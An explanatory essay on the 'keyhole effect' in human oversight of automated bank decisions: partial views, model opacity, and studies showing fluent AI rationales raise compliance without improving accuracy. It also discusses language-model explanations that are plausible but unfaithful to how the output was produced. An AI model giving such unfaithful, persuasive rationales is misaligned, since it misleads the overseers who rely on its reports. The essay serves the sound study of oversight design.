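# The keyhole effect in human oversight of automated decisions

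## What the keyhole effect is and where the idea comes from

The keyhole effect is the difficulty of understanding something large when only a small part of it is visible at a time. The term comes from research on computer displays in the 1980s, when engineers were moving the controls of power plants and other industrial processes onto screens. People who supervise automated decisions face the same difficulty, including staff at banks and trading firms who oversee systems that lend money, stop payments and place orders.

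A fraud reviewer at a bank might have to decide whether to release or refuse a £4,800 transfer that an automated system has stopped. Her screen shows a risk score of 87 out of 100, three reasons (new payee, unusual amount, unfamiliar device) and a queue of forty more cases. The score may rest on several hundred facts about the customer, the payee and the device, but she sees only three. She does not see how much each reason contributed to the score, whether the system stopped fifty similar payments that morning after a faulty update, or what happened to the last customer she refused. Any of these could change her decision, but to find out she would have to leave the screen and know where to look, while the queue grows.

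The reviewer is an overseer, a person charged with approving, monitoring or stopping the decisions of an automated system. She is "in the loop" because the payment waits until she approves it. A risk manager who watches a trading program and may step in is "on the loop" because the program's orders go out unless he intervenes. The software company Dataiku (2025) applies these terms to finance, borrowing them from Bonnie Docherty's 2012 report on autonomous weapons for Human Rights Watch. A narrow view is a bigger problem for the risk manager, because he has to notice for himself that there is a case to examine, while the reviewer has it put in front of her.

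The reviewer has two separate problems. One is partial information, meaning she sees only some of the facts that bear on the decision. The other is opacity, meaning she cannot tell from the screen how the system reached its score. Either problem can occur without the other. A bank could give her the customer's entire file and leave her with no idea why the score is 87. Or it could use a rule anyone can read, such as "hold every transfer above £4,000 to a new payee", and she would still not know that the payee is the customer's landlord.

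With forty cases waiting, she will probably settle on a heuristic, such as "refuse anything above 80." A heuristic is a decision rule that saves time or effort by ignoring some of the available information. If she relies on the score instead of examining the evidence herself, psychologists call this automation bias. If she changes or rejects the system's proposal, this is called an override.

### Control rooms and soda straws

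David Woods, a psychologist by training, joined the research centre of the engineering firm Westinghouse in 1979 and worked there on control-room equipment for power plants. A single screen could replace many separate instruments, and designers could keep adding displays behind it almost without limit, but an operator saw only a tiny fraction of the data at any moment. *The Keyhole Effect* (Reddy, 2026) credits Woods's 1984 paper on visual momentum with first identifying the problem: when the information outgrows the screen, people see one small piece at a time, spend effort on navigation and get lost.

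Operators get lost among the displays for fairly mundane reasons. When a pressure reading turns red, the operator has to decide whether the change matters, think of other readings that might explain it, and remember which displays show them. The operator then has to call up each display and find the right number while keeping the earlier ones in mind, and also clear away the windows that pile up. This extra work tends to come when the plant is in trouble and the operator has the least attention to spare for finding displays. In ordinary life, peripheral vision handles much of this work, because people notice movement to the side and turn to look. A screen provides no equivalent unless a designer adds one.

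Woods used the term "visual momentum" to mean, roughly, how easily a person keeps their bearings when moving from one computer display to another. The term came from the study of film, where it concerned how a cut between scenes affects a viewer's grasp of what is going on. *Visual Momentum Redux* (Bennett and Flach, 2012) defines it as the extent to which an interface supports moves between screens, within a screen, and within a single display on a screen. To improve it, Woods recommended a "long shot" of the whole to step back to, landmarks that stay put, some overlap between one view and the next, and a layout that uses position to carry meaning. Bennett and Flach thought the concept had been well received but was possibly still underrated a quarter of a century later.

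In 1997 Woods returned to the subject with Jennifer Watts in a handbook chapter called *How Not to Have to Navigate Through Too Many Displays*. Better navigation helps a person who already knows which number they want, but it does much less for someone who doesn't know which part of the data to look at, as is often true of an overseer. The fraud reviewer could open the log of this morning's software updates, but she has no reason to suspect one.

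The next setting was search and rescue. Rescue workers who send robots into collapsed buildings see the site through the robot's camera, and they complain that it is like looking through a soda straw. Voshell, Woods and Phillips recognised the keyhole effect in that complaint. For *Overcoming the Keyhole in Human-Robot Coordination* (2005), they built a search-and-rescue simulation based on the response at the World Trade Center and used it to test new interfaces. The interfaces drew on the work of the perceptual psychologist James Gibson and were meant to help a distant observer perceive what a place allows one to do, for instance whether a gap is wide enough to drive through.

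Their pilot studies showed that the usual performance scores were inadequate for analysing how people controlled the robot and explored with it. A count of rooms reached, for example, would miss that an operator had been lost for ten minutes before reaching the right one. The researchers therefore developed a measure of how much the robot's path twisted, based on fractal dimension. A straight path has a dimension of 1, and a path that doubles back until it nearly fills the floor has a dimension close to 2. Craighead (2009), in *Using fractal dimension to assess robot operator search skill*, tried a related calculation as a gauge of how well 25 volunteers searched with a simulated robot.

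The study's evidence is about space, so it would be a stretch to expect an effect of the same size among bank reviewers. The point about measurement does seem to carry over. A bank that counts cases cleared per hour learns little about whether its reviewers understood those cases.

### From the display to the decision

In the early 1990s, Woods and his colleagues described a halfway case from his own field, an AI system that monitored a process and diagnosed its faults. When a reading went wrong, the number on the screen changed from white to red while the program tested the component, then to purple once the program had diagnosed an abnormal condition. This told the operator that the number was abnormal, but the operator had to search other displays to find out how it was abnormal, why it mattered at that moment, and whether it was worth interrupting other work.

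The fraud score of 87 presents the same problem as the purple number, but more is now hidden. In the control room, the hidden part was mostly other screens, which an operator with enough time could call up. For the reviewer, it also includes the system's inputs, reasoning and effects. Some inputs may come from outside suppliers who do not share them. The reasoning may exist only as a very long calculation that no one has turned into a form a person could read. The effects fall on a customer who misses a rent payment next week, or on other firms whose programs react to an order within milliseconds. The reviewer cannot call up any of this on a screen. Woods's remedies therefore solve only part of the problem, because an overview and landmarks only help a person find information that the firm has recorded and could display.

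A narrow view can also be narrow in different ways, depending on where the overseer stands. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as deliberate activity meant to reduce the risks of using an AI system, in which people monitor what it does and intervene when action is needed. They divide the work into layers. In real-time oversight a person corrects or halts single outputs before they do harm. In systemic oversight someone watches results in bulk, over days or weeks, and retrains or redesigns the system. (They add a compliance layer, which enforces regulations and contracts.)

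At the bank, the reviewer sees one payment at a time, so she cannot see a pattern across payments. If the system stops the transfers of one nationality twice as often as everyone else's, each case may still look reasonable to her. The analyst has the totals, where the pattern would show, but can't see individual details such as the landlord. Both have a keyhole view, and each sees something the other misses, which is a decent argument for having people at both levels.

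### What the keyhole takes from an overseer

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, offer a way to say what the loss consists of. They take the main purpose of oversight to be the reduction of risk, and ask what a person must have in order to serve it. Their answer has four parts:

- causal power, the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects;
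- epistemic access, which is sufficient knowledge of the situation in which one has to decide;
- self-control, in the sense of being able to choose a course of action and carry it through;
- fitting intentions, so that the person actually wants to reduce the risk.

The keyhole effect is mainly a loss of epistemic access. According to Sterz and colleagues, an overseer needs to understand what the system is doing and what state it is in, the risks and benefits involved, the available means of influencing the system, what each intervention would lead to, and which of those results is best. The fraud reviewer understands her means of influence reasonably well, since she has two buttons and knows what they do, but she knows almost nothing about the state of the system. She can guess at the effects of a refusal, but nobody reports them back to her.

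According to Sterz and colleagues, an overseer may be unsure or even ignorant about parts of the situation, as long as she knows enough to achieve the purpose of the oversight. So if the three reasons on the screen settle the case, the reviewer needs nothing more, and a fuller screen would only slow her down. But she usually can't tell whether they do, because a view that leaves out the decisive fact looks just like one that contains everything relevant.

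The loss also reduces causal power in practice, though not by definition. Sterz and colleagues warn against "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work. The reviewer's buttons do work, but a reviewer who cannot tell a bad refusal from a good one gets little use out of the power to reverse refusals. Gaube and colleagues accordingly treat the capacity to intervene as depending on both understanding and control.

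The keyhole effect also bears on blame. Sterz and colleagues argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control are together enough for moral responsibility, and that an effective overseer is a morally responsible one with fitting intentions. If that is right, a bank that names a well-meaning reviewer as the accountable person but gives her too little to judge by has named someone who is not morally responsible, even if her contract makes her accountable. One could reply that she should have refused to sign off on what she could not see. I can't easily rule that reply out in general, though it is weaker when the reviewer has forty cases waiting and a target to meet.

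### Two neighbouring problems

An overseer can also miss things that are in full view. In attentional tunnelling, a person's attention narrows to one part of a display while the information they need is elsewhere on it. The Apollo 13 accident of 1970 shows how much can go unnoticed on an open screen, though the display was at least as much at fault as anyone's attention. The controller responsible for the spacecraft's oxygen supply had the pressure of tank 2 on his screen, among 54 changing numbers. It stood at 996 pounds per square inch, rose to 1,008 a second later, and fell to 19 within another three seconds. Nobody saw it happen, and the team took 54 minutes to work out that the tank had exploded. A larger window would not have helped the controller, but a graph of the pressure over time might have.

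Boredom is a different problem. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a person overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. They class this as a loss of self-control, since the knowledge may be available but the person is no longer in a state to take it in. Hallsworth, in *Who wants to be the human in the loop?*, makes a similar distinction between the burden of verifying too much and the decay of vigilance when too little happens. He points out that both can affect the same person on the same day, and that they call for almost opposite responses. The keyhole effect is closer to the burden of verifying, because each check through a narrow view takes extra steps. Sending more alerts may help a bored overseer pay attention, but it would only give the fraud reviewer a longer queue.

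### How settled the term is

"Keyhole effect" is an established term with a traceable history in research on displays and remotely operated robots, but in writing about the oversight of automated decisions it is closer to a useful analogy. Sterz and colleagues base their account on epistemic access, and Gaube and colleagues base theirs on monitoring and intervention. *Illusion of Control*, a 2025 workshop paper on generative AI in finance, raises a similar concern. Its abstract contrasts the limits of human thought and reaction time with the speed of automated markets, and proposes automated safeguards in place of much human intervention. The abstract does not use the term "keyhole effect", and the mismatch in speed would remain even if a trader could see everything.

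Reddy recently tried to apply the idea to work with AI, but he writes about data analysis through chat windows, where earlier results scroll out of sight, and does not try to explain why overseers approve bad decisions. He proposes a formula for overload that compares the number of items a person needs with the number on the screen and the few that working memory can hold at once.

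## How a partial view limits what an overseer can judge

An overseer with a partial view has to remember whatever the screen no longer shows, and some wrong decisions look exactly like right ones on her screen. A better memory or a tidier screen would help with the remembering, but not with telling those decisions apart.

### Memory load

Reddy's formula for overload counts the items a person has nowhere to keep:

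O = max(0, m − v − W)

m is the number of items a person needs to reason correctly, v is the number that stay visible, and W is the number that working memory can hold, which Reddy puts at about four. O is the overload, and the "max" keeps it from going below zero when working memory has spare capacity.

Reddy's example has eight relevant items. In a chat window that shows one item at a time, a person has to remember the other seven but can hold only four in memory, so O = 8 − 1 − 4 = 3. If a designer adds a strip that keeps four items in view, O = 8 − 4 − 4 = 0. For the fraud reviewer, the eight items might be the score, the three reasons, the customer's usual payments, the payee's history, the device's history and the number of similar payments the system has stopped that morning. If each item has its own page, three of them will be neither on screen nor in her memory by the time she has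 opened them all.

Reddy describes these values as illustrative. He also suggests that the chance of an error might follow the curve 1 − e^(−λO), where λ is a constant that someone would have to measure, but he presents this as a hypothesis and says other curves might fit better. It can't be exactly right as it stands, because it gives no chance of error at all when O is zero, and people make mistakes with everything in front of them. The formula also treats every item as equally important, and counts a screen showing four of the eight items as no worse than one showing seven. (Reddy sketches a longer version with weights for how important and how visible each item is.)

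A bigger difficulty for oversight is that someone has to know what belongs in m. A data analyst who has set five filters can list them, but the fraud reviewer won't think to count the log of software updates. She may count only the score and the three reasons. All four are on the screen, so O is zero, but she can still miss the fact that would settle the case. The formula describes the strain of keeping track of the items a person knows about, and a reviewer who knows about very few of the relevant items may feel no strain.

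### A ceiling on what the overseer can catch

Suppose the system stops two transfers, one a theft and the other a month's rent, and the reviewer's screen shows the same score of 87 and the same three reasons for both. Any fixed rule she applies to what is on the screen, however sophisticated, will give both transfers the same verdict because the screen shows no difference between them, so one verdict will be wrong.

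Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions and gets 20 of them wrong. In 8 of the 20, the reviewer's screen shows some sign of the error. The other 12 look just like correct decisions. A reviewer who spots 90% of the visible errors catches about 7 of the 20 (0.9 × 8 = 7.2), and a perfect reviewer would catch 8. More training or more time per case can't raise the total above 8 unless the reviewer uses some of that time to check information that isn't on the screen.

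Apart from the 8 visible errors, she sees no sign of trouble in the remaining 992 decisions, and 980 of those are sound. If she overturned half of the 992 at random, she would catch about 6 more errors but also reverse about 490 sound decisions.

The share of errors the reviewer catches is the share that show on the screen multiplied by the share of those she spots, here 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. If the bank redesigned the screen to show 14 of the 20 errors instead of 8, a reviewer who spotted only 60% of those shown would catch about 8, as many as a perfect reviewer would catch with the old screen. But a fuller screen takes longer to read, which may lower the share she spots, so the bank would have to measure both shares.

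Errors that don't show on the reviewer's screen are hard to measure. A supervisor who audits her work on the same screen will find that she caught 7 of the 8 visible errors, and will probably be satisfied, because he can't see the other 12 either. The bank would have to learn about those from complaints, later reports of fraud, or full investigations of a random sample of cases. Fully investigating 100 of the 992 unremarkable decisions would turn up only one or two of the hidden errors on average. That is a lot of work to find so few, but it would give the bank a rough idea of how many it was missing.

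### Why people do not notice the gap

In *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996) tested whether people are more cautious when they know they have only part of the evidence. They gave 137 students six short legal cases. Some students read the background to each case and the arguments of both sides. Others read only the background for two cases, and the background plus one side's arguments for the other four. The experimenters repeatedly told this group that they were missing part of the material. All the students estimated how many of 20 jurors, who had read everything, had voted for the plaintiff.

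Students who read only the plaintiff's arguments guessed 12.3 votes on average, those who read only the defendant's guessed 9.5, and those who read both guessed 11.3. The missing arguments contained no new facts, so students who read one side could have worked out much of the other side's case from the background.

The students also gave a range that they were 90% sure contained the true number, so a narrower range meant more confidence. The ranges averaged 10.4 votes wide for students with one side's arguments and 11.1 for students with both. The difference is small, but the students with less information were more confident without being more accurate, and those who had read only the plaintiff's arguments were less accurate. The difference was the same size when 203 other students watched actors deliver the arguments on video.

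In the first experiment, one-sided evidence swayed the students most when both sides had strong arguments, presumably the cases where a bank most needs a person's judgement. The students with partial information also grew more confident from one case to the next, while those who saw both sides grew less confident. A reviewer with a partial view might likewise grow more confident as she works through a queue, though six cases in a classroom are weak evidence for that.

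According to Brenner and colleagues, people's confidence depends mainly on how consistent the information in front of them is, and arguments from one side are more consistent than arguments from both. The fraud reviewer's screen is one-sided because it lists three reasons to stop the payment and none to let it through. "New payee, unusual amount, unfamiliar device" makes a coherent story of theft, but the bank would see the same things if a customer had just moved flat and bought a new phone.

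In their last experiment, Brenner and colleagues tried a simple remedy on 149 students, who each read one side's arguments in two cases. Half of them first rated whether the other side's arguments would be weaker or stronger than the ones they had read. The estimates of plaintiff's readers and defendant's readers were 7.1 votes apart without that question and 2.7 apart with it. On average the students rated the missing side as only slightly weaker, so their mistake seems to have been not thinking about it much, rather than thinking it weak. A bank could ask its reviewers a similar question ("how strong is the case for releasing this payment?") at almost no cost. It would help most where the reviewer can guess what the missing facts might be, such as a landlord, and less where she is unlikely to imagine them, such as a faulty update.

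Brenner's students knew that something was missing, but Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024), in *The illusion of information adequacy*, studied people who didn't. They recruited 1,261 people online in the United States to read about a school whose water supply was drying up and say whether it should merge with another school. A control group of 252 read three arguments for merging, three for staying separate and one neutral point. The others read the neutral point and only one side's three arguments.

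People given about half the information rated its adequacy as highly as the control group, which had all of it, and felt just as competent to decide. They were also more confident, at 71 out of 100 compared with 65 for the control group. Those who read the arguments for merging were 33 percentage points more likely than the control group to recommend a merger, and those who read the opposite arguments were 32 points less likely.

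Gehlbach and colleagues acknowledge that their participants would naturally feel well informed, since they had no way of knowing that arguments were missing. They answer that people are often in this position outside the laboratory. An overseer's position is somewhere between those of the participants in the two experiments. She knows that the score rests on more than three facts, as Brenner's students knew about the absent side, but she may not know what the other facts are. Neither study tested people at their own jobs with money at stake, so a bank shouldn't expect effects of the same size.

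Gehlbach and colleagues also gave half of the people with partial information a second article containing the remaining arguments. They expected these people to keep their first opinion. Most did, but enough changed their minds that the groups ended up recommending a merger about as often as the control group. Their confidence also fell slightly, from 71 to 67. This suggests that missing facts can still correct a judgement if they reach the overseer in time, although people with a stake in their first answer, or strong views on the subject, may be harder to persuade.

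### Professionals with too much to look at

Experience doesn't remove the problem. *Predicting Vulnerabilities in Computer-Supported Inferential Analysis under Data Overload* (Patterson, Roth and Woods, 2001) describes a study that observed ten professional intelligence analysts with 7 to 30 years of experience. They were asked why the first Ariane 5 rocket exploded in June 1996 and what happened as a result, a question outside their usual field. They had three to four hours, a keyword search and about 2,000 documents, nine of which the researchers considered especially informative.

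The results cover eight of the ten analysts. One of the others researched the wrong satellite failure, and the other refused to continue without a printer because he worked by laying documents side by side and marking the discrepancies, which is a sensible way to increase v. The eight each narrowed their searches to between 22 and 419 documents, chose from those by date and title, opened between 4 and 29, and relied heavily on no more than four. All of them missed some of the nine best documents without realising it.

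Four of the eight based their accounts at least partly on one of the nine best documents, and they made no false statements in their closing briefings. The other four made six false statements between them.

| Averages per analyst | Relied on at least one of the best documents | Relied on none of them |
|---|---|---|
| Years of experience | 10.5 | 11 |
| Minutes spent | 78 | 32 |
| Documents opened | 22 | 7 |
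| False statements | 0 | 1.5 |

Patterson and colleagues think persistence explains the difference, and they found little support for nine other explanations. It is hard to be sure, because each group had only four people and the study did not control how long anyone worked. A careful analyst may both search longer and check more of what she says.

One analyst was limited both by memory load and by the reports he never opened. He read two reports that contradicted each other about why the rocket had swivelled, and gave no sign of noticing. He could see only one report at a time, so to catch the conflict he had to remember the first while reading the second. He also announced that the accident had ended the scientific programme whose satellites were on board. An early report had said so, but later reports, which he never opened, said that all four satellites would be rebuilt. Even a perfect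 memory would not have prevented this mistake. He stopped searching because he judged from the remaining titles that he would find nothing new.

Several analysts said aloud that they should run another search, but didn't. Each new search erased the record of what they had opened and how they had arranged their windows. Plant operators make a similar choice, according to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The Effects of Interface Management Tasks on Crew Performance and Safety* (2002). For that study, O'Hara, Brown and colleagues reviewed the literature, interviewed specialists from many industries, walked through scenarios at seven process-control facilities and drew on two simulator studies.

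Operators may have to find the right display among thousands, and O'Hara and colleagues found evidence of two problems that result. Searching for displays can take so much of an operator's attention that too little is left for the plant. Operators may also stay focused on the plant and not open the displays, and so make decisions without information that the system holds. They often preferred whatever was already on the screen to the display best suited to the task.

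They were reluctant to look for other displays even when they weren't busy. Some didn't know where the information was, and some didn't know how to set up the display they wanted. Many said their training had hardly covered it. So a fraud reviewer with time to spare may not open the customer's full file, even if the bank has made every page available to her.

The control-room evidence is broad but not very precise. O'Hara and colleagues found very few direct studies of the question in complex workplaces. A panel of specialists judged that a poorly designed conversion to computer screens could make accidents more likely or more serious, but they were assessing a hypothetical plant rather than counting accidents.

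### What widens the view

The operators had already found a partial remedy. Their screens could show almost anything anywhere, but many operators set them up once and left them alone so that each reading stayed in the same place. In control rooms with both old instruments and new screens, they often turned to the old instruments when things got difficult. An operator who knows where a reading belongs can check it at a glance and may notice an odd pattern without looking for one.

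The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission study recommends designing for this habit, for example by adding screens, reserving some of them for an overview of the plant, and putting everything a task requires on one page. Such pages can look crowded, but operators in one of the earlier studies came to like dense displays once they were used to them. More screens cost money and take up space, and the study doesn't estimate how many errors any of these changes would prevent.

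Computerised displays can also make the work easier. In another study for the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission, crews handled plant disturbances in full-scale simulations after computerised procedures, a new alarm system and graphic displays were added to a conventional control room. The new equipment supported the crews' performance and reduced their workload, and the crews liked it. Moving to screens can therefore narrow an operator's view or improve it, depending on what the screens show.

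Even with an overview, a person still has to notice what has changed, and people are bad at that, especially after looking away. St. John, Smallman and Manes (2005) measured how much different tools help in *Recovery from Interruptions to a Dynamic Monitoring Task*. They had 35 members of the public watch about 50 aircraft on a simulated naval display and report significant changes, such as an aircraft speeding up or turning towards the ship. The screen went blank five times in each 15-minute session, for either 30 seconds or two minutes, while the aircraft kept moving.

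Each participant worked with one of five versions of the display:

- a plain map;
- a map with an instant replay, which showed the last interruption again at 20 times normal speed;
- a replay in which red triangles marked the aircraft that had changed;
- red triangles on the live map, with no replay;
- a table that listed each change with its time, the aircraft and a short description.

People using the table reported changes 57% faster than people with the plain map, missed none, and made the fewest mistakes about what had changed. People using the live map with triangles also missed few changes, but they made more mistakes than any other group, because a triangle showed which aircraft had changed but not how, so people guessed.

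Instant replay was worse than no help. After an interruption, its users took 32 seconds to report a change, compared with 23 seconds with the plain map and 10 with the table, and they reported only half of the changes. They still pressed the button about 30 times a session. St. John and colleagues think people overrate their own powers of observation, so an exact replay seems more useful than it is. A bank that chooses a tool by asking its reviewers which one they prefer may well choose a less effective one.

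Only about seven people, all amateurs, used each version, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere. A more basic limit is that the table listed only the kinds of change its designers had decided in advance to count as significant, so it can help an overseer judge only problems that someone has foreseen. On the fraud reviewer's screen, a line reading "software update at 08:10, fifty similar payments stopped since" would supply the fact she was missing, but only if someone had thought to track updates alongside payments.

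A list can also grow too long for anyone to read, or too long for its window. At Citigroup in 2022, a trader could see only the top of a long list of warnings. Even when people can see everything, they may have little idea where to look. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave specialists in computer science and psychology 82 student answers marked by an AI system, a sample solution, and 20 minutes to check the marks, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. They felt they had more success when they worked out what the system was good and bad at and used this to decide where to look for errors. When asked to design a better screen, they wanted, among other things, some insight into how the system reached its marks.

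## How opacity keeps an overseer from checking the reasons

An overseer can see every relevant fact and still be unable to tell whether the system used those facts sensibly. Suppose a self-employed electrician applies to a bank for £9,000 to replace her van. The bank's automated system scores her at 40, and the bank refuses anyone who scores below 55. A loan officer reviews the refusal with the electrician's whole file open, including her debts, six years of repayments and every payment into her account. Assume the system used only what is in the file, so that partial information plays no part in the example.

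The officer still doesn't know how the system got from the file to a score of 40. It may have counted self-employment heavily against the applicant, or given her clean repayment record almost no weight. It may have treated two months of low deposits as a sign of a failing business, when the cause was a broken wrist. The officer can decide for himself whether she would repay the loan, but if he disagrees with the score, he can't tell whether he or the system has missed something.

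### Why the officer can't see the reasoning

The reasoning may be secret because the bank buys its scores from a supplier who won't disclose the formula. A different contract could fix that. In other cases the bank has the formula but the officer lacks the training to read it. One bank developer described this problem to Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2025), who interviewed twenty finance professionals for *Trade-offs in Financial AI*. A business team couldn't follow his charts of how much each fact contributed to a credit score, because the team was used to the coefficients of an older kind of statistical model. He translated the charts by hand, sorting the facts by whether their effect on the score was direct, inverse or more complicated.

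Complexity is harder to remove. A credit model may add up the results of thousands of small decision trees, each a short series of yes-or-no questions about the applicant. An engineer with full access can read any one tree and still not know why the total came to 40. A training course wouldn't help the officer much, because nobody else at the bank can follow the calculation either.

A bank can avoid the problem by choosing a simpler model. According to Evite and colleagues, scorecards and other readable models remain common in regulated lending because they are easy to audit. These models may be less accurate on complicated data, but Evite and colleagues cite a 2023 study of credit scoring in which some were only slightly less accurate. A bank that prefers a complex model usually adds an explanation afterwards, and how much this helps the officer depends on what the explanation contains.

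### A score, a list of factors and a written rationale

If the officer has only the score, he can confirm that 40 is below 55. The bank's analysts can check whether past borrowers who scored 40 defaulted more often than those who scored 60. Neither check would reveal that the system had misread this file.

Suppose the bank adds the main factors: "self-employed, −10; irregular income, −10". The officer can now look at the deposits, find the two low months and ring the electrician to ask about them. He can also object if the bank shouldn't be using one of the factors. He will find it harder to judge whether a factor deserves its weight. In a project that the same bank developer described, having a personal loan but no credit card counted against a customer, the opposite of what one might expect. A factor that seems odd to the officer may be a mistake, or it may reflect a real pattern that nobody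 had noticed before.

The numbers are also less informative than they seem. Banks often calculate them with SHAP, a method that divides the gap between a typical score and the applicant's score among the facts about her. If the typical score is 60, there are 20 points to divide. The method adds the facts one at a time, records how far each one moves the score, repeats this for every possible order and averages each fact's effect.

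Suppose the system takes off 20 points only when an applicant is self-employed and also has an irregular income. The method assigns all 20 points to whichever fact it adds second, so each fact averages 10 across the two orders. A system that took off 10 points for each fact separately would produce the same list, and so would one that took off a total of 20 points for either fact or both.

The officer needs to know which system he is dealing with once he learns about the broken wrist and wants to disregard the irregular income:

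| How the system treats the two facts | Factors on the officer's screen | Score without the irregular income | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes off 20 only if both are present | −10 and −10 | 60 | Approve |
| Takes off 10 for each | −10 and −10 | 50 | Refuse |
| Takes off 20 if either is present | −10 and −10 | 40 | Refuse |

A language model could turn the list into a written rationale: "The applicant's income has been irregular over the past year. As a sole trader she has little protection if work falls off again, which raises the risk of missed payments." The officer can check the first sentence against the file. The second is a reasonable argument, but it would be just as reasonable if the score had come from something else. The rationale also doesn't help him work out which row of the table he is in.

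### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it describes what actually produced the output. Some financial firms are experimenting with language models that translate SHAP values into prose, and Evite and colleagues warn that the result may be plausible without being faithful. A language model given only the list of factors can't reveal more about the credit model than the list does, and it may add a plausible reason that wasn't on the list. One of their interviewees warned that such an explanation may have little to do with the actual input and that people had to keep checking by hand.

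Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Narrative AI Advantage?* that even when a language model makes the decision itself, its rationale isn't a record of its workings. In their view, the model produces the recommendation and the rationale by the same process of predicting likely text, so the rationale is a plausible story that fits the recommendation. For *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to give its answer before its reasons, so the written reasons can't have been steps towards the written answer. The reasons may still match the calculation that produced the answer, but a reader can't tell from the text.

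None of this measures how often stated reasons are wrong. A bank could measure that for its own system by changing files and scoring them again. If the stated reason is irregular income, an analyst can replace the two low months with normal ones and see whether the score changes. A score that stays at 40 wouldn't prove the reason false, because in the last row of the table irregular income does count, yet removing it alone changes nothing. The analyst would have to test combinations of changes, and an officer with a queue of cases is unlikely to have time for that.

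### Whether people decide better with explanations

A common reply to worries about opacity is that the system should explain itself. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noted in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that in the early studies that reported a benefit from explanations, the system was much more accurate than the people it advised. Explanations brought people closer to the system's accuracy, but the system would have done better still on its own.

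Bansal and colleagues chose tasks at which people and the system were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer questions from a law school admission test. On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the system 84%. People who saw the system's recommendation and its confidence were right 89% of the time, so combining the two corrected some of the mistakes each made alone. When the system also highlighted the words behind its recommendation, people were right 88% of the time.

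The explanations made people more likely to accept the recommendation whether it was right or wrong, and the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. The book reviews were a partial exception, since explanations improved people's accuracy on them when the system was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the system's mistakes on those reviews were easy to see, so people may have learned to rely on it less.

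In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argued that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the effort of doing the task themselves or accepting the answer. If reading the explanation is as much work as the task, many won't bother. The researchers tested this with mazes. Participants had to pick the right exit out of four, with advice from a simulated AI system that was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the system's proposed path highlighted on the maze. When the system was wrong, the path went through a wall.

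In the small and medium mazes, people accepted wrong advice about as often whether or not they were shown the path. In the largest, a grid of 50 by 50 squares, showing the path made them less likely to accept it, because following a line and looking for a wall is much easier than solving the maze. Written directions ("left, up, right, up") worked no better than no explanation, even though they described the same path. People were also less likely to accept wrong advice when each correct answer earned a bonus of 50 cents rather than one cent.

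These results show that explanations can help, but errors were easier to see in the mazes than they are in a credit file. The walls were on the screen, and a path through a wall is certainly wrong. In one version of the experiment, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong answer. A bank can't give its officers the same help, because if it could detect its system's errors, it would correct them. The electrician's irregular income is a fact, but whether it justifies a refusal is a judgement, and the officer can't settle that by studying the file more closely.

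### What changes when the explanation is well written

Language models can now produce a fluent rationale for almost any recommendation. Marusich and colleagues tested the effect of such rationales on 320 people, who had to predict whether a student would pass a class or whether a person earned above a certain amount. They were given a table of facts about each person and a prediction from OpenAI's GPT-4o. For the students, the model used the same kind of facts as the table, so participants mainly couldn't see how it had reached its answer. Some saw only the prediction, while others also saw a rationale in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

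The rationales made no meaningful difference to accuracy. People followed the model more often with a neutral rationale than with the prediction alone, and in an unplanned analysis, much of the increase came from cases in which the model was wrong. People followed the extremely persuasive rationales less often than the neutral ones and took longer to decide, perhaps because the persuasion was excessive. Participants learned after every case whether they had been right, which should have helped them notice when to distrust the model.

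The participants were members of the public, and GPT-4o was no longer a current model by the time the data had been collected. Marusich and colleagues gave the same prompts to newer models and found the output similar enough that they don't expect a different pattern, but they haven't tested this on people.

Lane and colleagues ran their experiment on a real selection process. In it, 228 people screened 48 entries to a competition on access to healthcare held by MIT Solve, a programme that funds social ventures. Seventy-two of the screeners were experts connected with the programme. Screeners worked alone, with pass-or-fail recommendations from the language model GPT-4, or with both recommendations and a written rationale.

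On subjective criteria, which call for personal judgement, screeners followed the recommendation 12 percentage points more often when it came with a rationale. On objective criteria, which concern measurable facts, the rationale made no significant difference. This is roughly what Vasconcelos and colleagues would predict, since facts are easier to check than matters of taste. Experts and other screeners responded similarly. Screeners who clicked around more before deciding were more likely to override the model when it rejected an entry on objective grounds, although they may have clicked more because they already had doubts.

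A second paper on the experiment, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), examines the quality of 3,002 decisions. Both groups with AI advice made better decisions than people working alone. The rationales made people more compliant but didn't improve their decisions more than bare recommendations did. Lane and colleagues found that people complied more when a rationale was persuasive and consistent across criteria, which suggests that they used coherence as a heuristic, much as the students who read one side of a legal case did.

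Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, reports less favourable results from what appears to be a later version of the research. Recommendations improved decisions only when they came without rationales. Screeners given rationales were especially likely to follow advice to reject, including for entries that an independent expert panel thought should go through. The two accounts differ on whether people given rationales did better than people with no AI, but adding rationales did not improve the quality of decisions in either. "Quality" here means agreement with an expert panel, which is a weaker standard than whether a borrower repaid.

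If the same thing happened at the bank, the system's rationales would make its mistaken refusals more convincing. The officer would approve more of them without feeling any less careful, and the rationales wouldn't help him find errors he would otherwise have missed.

### Feeling that one understands

According to Wright, the researchers think fluent rationales can create an "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people believe they understand how something works better than they do. Here, the illusion comes from reading a convincing account. The loan officer might finish the paragraph about sole traders feeling that he knows why the electrician scored 40.

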